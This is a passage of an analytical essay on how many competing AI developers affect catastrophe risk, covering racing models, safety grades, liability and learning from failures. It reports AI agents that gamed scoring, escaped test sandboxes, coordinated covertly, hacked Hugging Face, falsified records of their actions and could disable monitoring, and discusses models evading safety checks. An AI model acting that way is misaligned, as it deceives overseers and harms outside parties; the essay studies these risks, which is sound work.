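Even where the curse is strong, making developers decide together has a drawback. The 2013 version of the paper points out that better coordination can strengthen groups that are already too powerful, such as a criminal cartel. If a few AI companies learned to act together, they might avoid more mistakes, but they would also have the kind of concentrated power that supporters of open models fear.

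### When one actor can block a good action

The curse reverses when an action requires everyone's consent. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that every signatory must ratify and United Nations Security Council resolutions, which any of the five permanent members can veto.

Suppose a treaty to limit dangerous AI development would be worth +1, and governments make the same kind of errors as the developers in the first table. The chance that at least one government wrongly rejects the treaty is 29% if two must join, 58% if five must join, and 97% if twenty must join. A treaty that needed only the United States and China to take effect would therefore be easier to start than one that needed twenty governments, but it would protect people less if the others stayed out.

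A government that recognises this problem should lower its threshold for accepting the treaty. Under the assumptions that gave two developers a threshold of 0.54, two governments should each accept the treaty unless they estimate its value to be below −0.54. This helps only if they disagree about what is good for the world, because a government that expects to gain from rejecting the treaty may do so even if it thinks the treaty would be good for the world.

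AI development could suffer from both versions of the curse at once. Any capable developer could start a dangerous project, and any government whose consent was essential could block the treaty meant to stop it. Either mistake would lead to more critical attempts. Requiring every developer's consent before a release would make developers release too little instead of too much. With five developers, it would block 58% of releases worth +1.

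## Whether the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone

Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic developer decides whether a dangerous project goes ahead. The least careful developer may similarly set the level of AI risk for everyone, which would make it a *weakest-link risk*. If AI risk works this way, four careful companies can't make up for a careless fifth, even by taking more precautions.

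### Three ways for individual efforts to combine

A *public good* benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what individuals contribute. Cutting carbon emissions works like this, because a tonne cut anywhere has the same effect.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the benefit everyone gets depends only on the smallest contribution. If each family on an island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the island floods when water gets over the lowest stretch. Under the *best-shot* rule, the benefit depends only on the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one good vaccine is enough.

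People who contribute voluntarily usually provide too little of a public good. Hirshleifer found that this shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. On the island, nobody can make up for a family that neglects its wall, so each family has a reason to build as high as its neighbours but no reason to build higher. With the vaccine, every laboratory can hope that another will do the work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions on people, and the results strongly confirmed them.

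In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues think each rule fits a different part of AI safety. Safety standards need broad participation, because developers may otherwise move to places with lighter rules. Monitoring follows the weakest-link rule, since unsafe development in one country can endanger all the others. Research is closer to best-shot, because one breakthrough could help every developer. But a breakthrough protects people only from the developers who adopt it, so the least careful developer may still matter afterward.

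Deliberate misuse probably comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem. Someone refused by one model can try another, so the most permissive model able to help largely sets the risk.

For accidents with misaligned AI, however, the total risk depends on every developer if their attempts are independent, though a very careless developer can dominate it. If four developers each carry a 1% risk and a fifth carries 20%, the cumulative risk is 23%. Removing the fifth developer would cut it to 3.9%, whereas making the other four completely safe would cut it only to 20%. If all five carried a 5% risk, the total would also be 23%, but removing any one of them would only lower it to 19%. How much the least careful developer matters therefore depends on how unequal the developers' risks are and on whether that developer's systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

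The families on the island also have no reason to want a low wall, whereas an AI company might gain by taking fewer precautions than its rivals. Two economic models of this incentive reach opposite conclusions about the effect of adding competitors.

### A race in which only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *m* is large, skill affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

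The teams also feel some *enmity*, *e*, towards one another. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*m*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*m*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at *s* = *m*/(*en*). When *m* is less than *en*, this gives:

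**risk of disaster = 1 − *m*/(*en*)**

When *m* is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

If *m* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Extra teams raise the risk by making everyone less careful, because a team that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to suffer from its own carelessness. They don't add separate chances of disaster, since only the winner's AI can cause one.

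The result can change when teams know more. The table uses the formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derive for each case, with enmity set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | *m* = 1, two teams | *m* = 1, five teams | *m* = 6, two teams | *m* = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 19% |

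More teams usually mean more danger, but the effect reverses when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. At *m* = 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

In this case only unskilled teams take risks. With two teams, a team cuts corners if its skill is below 1.5 out of 6. The most skilled team always wins, so there is danger only if both teams are below 1.5, which happens one time in 16. The winner's average risk is then one third, so the total risk is 2.1%. Five teams feel more pressure, and each cuts corners if its skill is below 3. But all five are below 3 only one time in 32, and the winner's average risk is then one sixth, so the total risk is 0.5%. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two when *m* is above about 3.8.

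The effect disappears when everyone's skill is public. The leader then knows how far ahead it is and gives up only as much safety as it must to stay ahead. At *m* = 6, the average skill gap between the top two teams is 2 when two teams compete and 1 when five do, so the leader must on average give up more safety when there are more teams.

The least careful team does not directly set the risk in any of these cases. When teams know only their own skill, the winner is the most careful team in the race. When skills are public, nobody runs the runner-up's AI, but the runner-up still limits how careful the leader can be without losing.

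The model assumes that the race produces one AI and that the slightest lead is enough to win. Neither assumption describes the AI industry well so far, since several companies sell rival models at once. If the losers' systems could also cause disasters, each would add its own risk to the figures in the table.

### A race in which anyone can cause a disaster

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which every developer finishes with a working product. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its AI, for instance by limiting what the AI may do without human approval. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if any developer's restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

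In this model, the most reckless developer determines how cautious all the others are. Suppose one developer is stricter than its loosest rival. Its strictness makes its product weaker but doesn't lower the risk, because the rival is already closer to the threshold. It therefore does better by loosening its restrictions to match the rival's. In any stable outcome, all developers choose the same restrictions, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others. The developer that most wants to win sets that level, because it has the strongest reason to loosen its restrictions. Competition therefore undermines much of Hirshleifer's encouraging result about weakest links.

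Polborn also works out the risk for a simple case, in which it rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. *N* is the number of developers, *π* is the value of winning to the most eager one, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and *α* measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest product. His result is equivalent to:

**risk / (1 − risk) = *απ*(*N* − 1) / (*N*(*N* + *π*))**

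The table assumes that winning is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe (*π* = 0.1). A product 10% stronger than its only rival wins 57% of the time at *α* = 3 and 95% at *α* = 30.

| Developers | Risk of catastrophe, at *α* = 3 | Risk of catastrophe, at *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer takes no risk because it has nobody to beat. Risk is highest with two developers, and each additional competitor makes everyone more careful. Polborn proves that this holds whenever the most eager developer would gain no more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

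The reason is that a small gain in strength matters less when there are more rivals. At *α* = 3, a developer that makes its product 1% stronger than its rivals' raises its chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points against one rival, 0.48 points against four and 0.27 points against nine. A catastrophe is just as fatal to the developer however many others die with it. So as competitors join, a developer gains less from recklessness but still faces most of the danger it creates. In the first version of Armstrong and his co-authors' race, the gain stays the same and the danger shrinks, because a losing team's carelessness can't hurt anyone.

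These are also the best outcomes the model allows. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, no developer gains by being careful alone, so complete recklessness is always stable too. Polborn follows Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle on the best of the stable outcomes, which may be optimistic for companies that don't trust one another.

Even the best outcome can be bad for everyone. In the 42% case, each of the two rivals faces a large chance of losing everything in exchange for a 50% chance of winning a prize worth a tenth of what it could lose. Both would be far better off under complete restraint, but neither can bring that about alone.

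Polborn's conclusion about numbers depends heavily on there being one unknown threshold for all developers. Since they all choose the same restrictions, either everyone is past the threshold or nobody is, and another developer at the same level adds no separate chance of disaster. His main historical example fits this well. During the Second World War, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If that had been possible, an equally powerful German bomb could have done it too, so a second project would not have added a separate chance of disaster.

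AI developers may share a threshold if they all rely on an alignment method that fails above some level of capability. But a company can also have an accident of its own, because of a faulty monitoring system or a badly designed test. When each developer adds a separate chance of failure, greater caution doesn't guarantee a lower total risk. If developers took the risks in the *α* = 3 column, but each one's technology had an independent threshold, the cumulative risk would rise from 13% with two developers to 23% with ten, even though each of the ten was much more careful than either of the two. Developers might behave differently in that situation, though, because each one's restraint would then reduce the total risk.

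### How far AI companies differ in care

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI, regularly rates AI companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The existential safety category covers a company's plans, research and internal controls for keeping very advanced AI from causing a catastrophe.

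| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The companies differ, and the three with failing overall grades come from the United States, China and Europe. But these grades don't measure how much riskier one company is than another. Mistral's score is an eighth of Anthropic's, but that doesn't make Mistral eight times as dangerous, especially if its models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. The index also rewards openness, and the four companies that didn't answer its survey (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) are all in the bottom half. Some of them may take precautions they haven't disclosed.

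The gap is much narrower for existential safety, where the best grade is a D+. If the reviewers are right, the least careful developer is only part of the problem, because raising every company to the standard of the best would still leave the world poorly protected.

Two newer ratings measure how models behave. In December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that a tracker had found large differences between leading models acting as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It tests open-weight models without separate safety filters, since a user who runs such a model can leave them out. Both ratings are useful for judging misuse, where the most permissive capable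 model matters most. They are less informative about how carefully a company trains its next model or whether it would stop if something went wrong.

Taken literally, Polborn's model predicts that all competitors will end up equally careful, but the grades don't fit this. Some precautions may cost little or even attract customers, and the companies may not all be competing for the same prize. Still, one trend looks like the behaviour he describes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some made the promise depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support the option of slowing down, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. These conditions would suit a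 company that thinks restraint is pointless unless its least careful rival shares it, but they would also suit one that doesn't want to stop.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against those that put speed first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement.

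### Agreements that raise the minimum

If careless competitors hold everyone back, a common minimum standard could help even the companies bound by it. The US government's main attempt at one is an accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

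In December the government's AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. Open Magazine lists Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, among the signers, while the December reports name his rocket company, SpaceX.

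If xAI counts as covered, the accord includes five of the nine companies in the safety index, and their average score is 1.8. The four outside it are Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France, which average 0.6. The two lowest-scoring companies are both outside the accord, so it could raise standards at xAI and Meta but can't raise the lowest standard in the world.

How much this matters depends on who is making critical attempts. If only the American leaders are close to building a system that could cause a catastrophe, the accord covers most of the relevant developers for now. If the Chinese companies are only months behind, that may soon change. In Polborn's model, a single lax competitor outside an agreement can destroy it, because the members' restraint would weaken their products without making anyone safer. Real agreements may be more durable, especially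 if governments enforce them and outsiders are too far behind to take many customers.

Audits also raise the minimum only if auditors apply a demanding standard and someone acts on their findings. A company that can choose its own auditor and ignore the report without penalty may change very little.

Developers could also reduce the risk by becoming less hostile to each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, agreeing on common aims and sharing discoveries. In their race with five teams, no knowledge of skill and *m* = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. With two teams, the same change cuts it from 50% to zero. But sharing discoveries can also reveal how close the competitors are, which often makes the race more dangerous in their model.

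### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

A company has little financial reason to prevent damage that it could never pay for. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites this estimate and proposes that when an AI company causes a catastrophe and can't cover the damages, the other frontier companies should have to pay the rest. The idea comes from US state insurance funds, in which surviving insurers cover the customers of a bankrupt one.

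Suppose a company can pay at most $500 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. A $10 billion precaution would halve that chance. It would save the public $25 billion on average but save the company only $2.5 billion, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. If five such companies shared the liability, they could pay up to $2.5 trillion in total, and the precaution would save them $12.5 billion on average. The other four would have good reason to demand the precaution or help pay for it.

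Friedman expects companies in this position to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for alignment. They might also insure one another, as large American law firms do, and charge riskier members more. This would give careful companies a financial interest in what careless ones do, and they may understand that work better than a regulator could.

One objection is that a company might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals should pay only after the responsible company has used up all its own money, which leaves that company with at least as much to lose as under ordinary liability law.

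Deciding each company's share is harder. Friedman wants riskier companies to pay more, and suggests estimating risk from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These mostly measure how big a company is. A large, careful company could pay more than a small, reckless one, which would give the reckless company little reason to improve.

The proposal also works only if courts hold AI companies responsible. They may soon have the chance, since *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. An American law might still be hard to enforce against a company in China.

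Even without such a law, AI companies already share some of the losses from one another's failures. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could devastate the industry, much as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant turned the American public against nuclear power. Because competitors would bear most of these losses, each developer has too little reason to be careful. The paper therefore argues that compulsory insurance might increase the industry's profits as well as public safety.

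These financial incentives are weakest for the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe permanently ended human control over AI, no court could collect damages and no insurer could pay a claim. Liability could still help if it made companies prevent smaller disasters that have the same causes, such as poor monitoring or weak security. It would do little about a danger that didn't first show up in smaller accidents.

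## Whether later developers learn from earlier failures

A small accident can prevent a bigger one if developers learn from it, including those who weren't involved. The formula for cumulative risk leaves out this learning, because it gives the hundredth attempt the same risk as the first. If developers learn fast enough, the total risk levels off as attempts increase, so a large number of attempts is much less alarming.

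### How fast the risk has to fall

Suppose the first critical attempt carries a 5% risk, and each later attempt carries half the risk of the one before it. The risks are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which add up to 10%. The cumulative risk can't exceed this sum, so it stays below 10% however many attempts are made, and approaches 9.7%.

If developers learn more slowly, so that attempt *k* has a failure risk of 5%/*k*, the risk is 2.5% on the second attempt and 0.05% on the hundredth. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the cumulative risk still approaches 100% as the number of attempts increases.

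| Attempts | No learning (always 5%) | Risk of 5%/*k* at attempt *k* | Risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 23% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 31% | 9.7% |

The total in the third column rises very slowly, reaching one half only after about 560,000 attempts. Even imperfect learning therefore helps greatly when there are dozens or hundreds of attempts.

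The cumulative risk levels off below 100% only if the per-attempt risks have a finite sum and no single attempt is certain to end in catastrophe. The chance of getting through an attempt with risk *p* is 1 − *p*, which is never larger than *e*^(−*p*), so the chance of getting through every attempt is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the risks. If the sum grows without limit, that chance falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than one half, so anyone who reaches that point has a better than even chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

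Even if the risks of successive attempts add up to a finite sum, the overall chance of at least one failure can be high. If the first attempt carried a 50% risk and the risk then halved each time, the overall chance would level off at 71%. If the risk started at 5% but fell by only a tenth with each attempt, the overall chance would level off at about 40%. The risk also has to keep falling. If it started at 5%, halved with each attempt until it reached 0.1%, and then stayed there, the overall chance would be about 67% after a thousand attempts.

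### Stopping after a caught failure

Developers probably learn more from a failure that they catch than from an attempt that goes well. The calculation that Clymer and colleagues made for one developer that shuts down its systems after catching a serious bid for control also works for a whole industry. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe and *c* the chance that it ends in a caught failure. Only the first attempt that ends in either way matters, so:

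**greatest possible cumulative risk = *s* / (*s* + *c*)**

If *s* is 1% and *c* is 9%, the limit is 10%, however many attempts follow.

This assumes that everyone stops after the first caught failure by any developer. If developers stop only after their own failures, each has its own 10% limit, and the limits combine like independent attempts.

| Developers | All stop after anyone's caught failure | Each stops only after its own |
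|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

A single developer that ignores every warning removes the limit. If nine developers stopped and the tenth made a hundred more attempts, those attempts alone would carry a 63% risk.

A permanent stop is also unrealistic, since companies that catch a failure usually fix something and start again. If the fix doesn't work, the restart brings another 10% risk. Ten such rounds carry a total risk of 65%, the same as ten developers that ignore one another. If each fix halves *s* and leaves *c* at 9%, the total risk levels off at about 19%.

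Delay also raises the limit. If five developers each make one attempt a month, and it takes two months for people to understand a caught failure and stop everyone, the ten attempts made in that time raise the limit from 10% to about 19%.

### The July 2026 incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It caused no irreversible harm, and the agents may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, so it probably wasn't a critical attempt. But it is an unusually well-documented example of how developers respond to a dangerous failure.

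OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident back to May. During training, agents meant to work separately began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. Some later used the service to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both problems in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next stage didn't know how significant these problems were.

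On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the notes. OpenAI then resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later.

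People at OpenAI therefore had two chances to stop the attack before it began. The first warning didn't reach the right people. After the second, the security team repaired the software without understanding what the agents had been using it for. So *c* has to mean the chance that people notice a failure, understand it and act on it, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody notices something odd. Eight weeks passed between the first warning and OpenAI's public announcement.

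OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In July, OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs, but not these tests.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work.

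In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers. A developer that only hid the answers better would therefore have left the models with much the same reason to attack.

Three people spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR took no payment and wrote that, apart from removals mentioned in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the public has only the company's account of why the warning in May led to no action.

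The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They admitted that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers, like those who study plane crashes, wouldn't depend on an invitation.

METR has since called for fuller investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would try to determine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects a full investigation could take weeks or months, and in that time other developers might make further attempts with the same flaw.

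### What other developers changed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic and an outside testing company had wrongly believed that the test environment had no internet access. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

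This is good evidence that discovering one developer's failure can help another developer. Anthropic might have found the incidents eventually, but it missed the first for about three months, then found all three within two days of starting to look.

Anthropic then paused some of its tests and training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to make sure each task can be solved. OpenAI's experience suggests that this check is sensible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

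Details of OpenAI's incident also helped Anthropic study the cause. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tried to break out and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much in the same simulations. The result supports the theory that rewarding a model for cheating can make it dangerous in other ways, though Anthropic doesn't think cheating is the only cause.

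OpenAI also changed its practices and now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one kind of training, and that Anthropic had resumed most of its paused training by September. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

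Both companies slowed down, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither was stopping. This was closer to the repeated restarts than to a permanent stop, so the benefit depends on how well the fixes work.

### Secrecy and the law

Anthropic could react quickly only because OpenAI had published something. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law on frontier AI didn't require a report. Developers have to tell the state about incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law exempts the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running. Even developers that have to notify the state don't have to tell the public. Such a law misses many of the failures other developers could learn the most from, because people caught them before anyone got hurt.

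Companies may also keep quiet to avoid lawsuits. On 4 August, three weeks before OpenAI's full report came out, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to the company about the attack. California sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public and misled it about safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had disclosed only 27 to the public.

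If that is right, other developers had a chance to learn from about a third of these incidents. Even partial disclosure can greatly reduce the risk. For the ten developers that heed only their own failures, the risk has a limit of 65%. If each caught failure had a one-in-three chance of becoming public and stopping everyone, the limit would fall to 25%. Full disclosure would lower it to 10%. The 25% figure assumes that the published failures are a random third. A company that held back the most alarming ones would help its rivals much less.

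The lawsuit could encourage openness by penalizing concealment. It could also discourage openness, because the state is using some of OpenAI's own publications against the company, and a cautious lawyer at another company might therefore advise publishing less. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

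One solution would be to make every developer report such incidents, but limit how courts can use the reports. Keeping quiet would then bring no legal advantage. But a careless company might escape some of the consequences, which would weaken its reason to prevent accidents. The auditors promised under the White House accord might also help, if they can share what they find.

### Dismissals and rivalry

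Information has to move inside a company before it can reach anyone else. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company told him it fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

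OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The two sides haven't published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. The researchers fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to disagree openly, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who doesn't know exactly what they are allowed to share may decide not to talk to investigators at all. That would be a serious loss after an incident in which an early warning failed to reach the right people.

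Rivalry gives companies another reason to play down their failures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic paused training while both were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. In July, Anthropic stressed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's and described its own as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later it also listed two alignment problems. Its models had explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic may have learned more in the meantime, but a company competing for customers and investors has a reason to prefer the less worrying explanation.

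Rivalry can also encourage disclosure, since a company that has disclosed its own failure has good reason to ask whether its competitors have had similar ones. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had publicly disclosed models escaping containment. By 19 August, Axios was describing cyber incidents reported by every major AI laboratory.

### Whether the lessons carry over to stronger systems

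Even if developers share everything, lessons from one generation of models may not apply to the next. Suppose each round of learning halves the risk, but each new generation is 50% more dangerous before anyone applies the lessons. The risk per attempt then falls by only a quarter each time. If the first attempt carries a 5% risk, the chance of at least one failure levels off at about 18%. If each generation is instead twice as dangerous as the last, learning only cancels out the added danger, so every attempt carries a 5% risk and the chance of at least one failure reaches 40% after ten attempts.

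Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues for a form of trial and error that accounts for this problem. It proposes running many different checks on a new model, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke it into misbehaving. If a check finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The essay also recommends that the developer share what it learned with other developers and governments. It argues that this approach will probably work fairly well for AI systems around the level of human experts, because such a system would find it very hard to evade half a dozen good checks at once.

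However, a developer that keeps retraining until a model passes the checks may end up selecting a model that is good at passing them. Suppose each try has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 49% chance of producing a misaligned one that the checks catch, and a 1% chance of producing a misaligned one that slips through. The model that finally passes has a 2% chance of being misaligned. If alignment is much harder, so that only 2% of tries succeed and 1% still slip through, that chance rises to 33%. Each try has the same 1% chance of letting a misaligned model through in both cases, but the second case takes far more tries on average before a model passes.

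According to the essay, the approach will probably become less effective once AI systems reason much better than people, because they might find ways around the checks that no human tester would think of. The hope is that by then, weaker but trustworthy AI systems will be able to do much of the safety research. That is plausible, but it requires the earlier systems to be aligned, and it may fail if a competitor moves ahead before the research is done.

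Stronger models may also become better at hiding their failures. In July, some agents worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If *s* stays at 1% but the chance of catching a failure falls from 9% to 1%, the limit on the cumulative risk rises from 10% to 50%, even if everyone stops after the first warning. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

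This makes a quiet period hard to interpret. If a year passed without any developer catching a serious failure, the fixes might have worked, or the models might have stopped leaving evidence that people could find. Developers could try to find out which by training some models to misbehave, secretly planting them, and measuring how many their own checks caught. A high catch rate would be reassuring about misbehaviour that people know how to imitate, but OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that future incidents may look different from the ones they have seen.

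## How fast the ability to make a critical attempt spreads

A system that only a handful of organisations can afford to build today may cost a hundredth as much within a few years. By then, those organisations will probably have built something stronger. The number of developers able to reach a fixed level of capability rises as reaching it gets cheaper, but the number working at the frontier may fall, because the most advanced systems cost more and more.

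### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys computation, and computation produces performance. Better chips improve the first conversion, and better algorithms improve the second. If a developer invests *i* dollars, *h* is the conversion from dollars to computation and *a* the conversion from computation to performance, then:

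**performance = *a*(*h*(*i*))**

The two kinds of improvement multiply. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years, which is growth by a factor of 1.4 a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image-recognition task every nine months, which is a reduction by a factor of 2.5 a year. Together these would cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

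Actual costs fell at a similar rate. The cost of training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

Followers also have shortcuts that the leader didn't. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. But it requires access to the stronger model, so it doesn't help followers copy a system that a leader keeps to itself.

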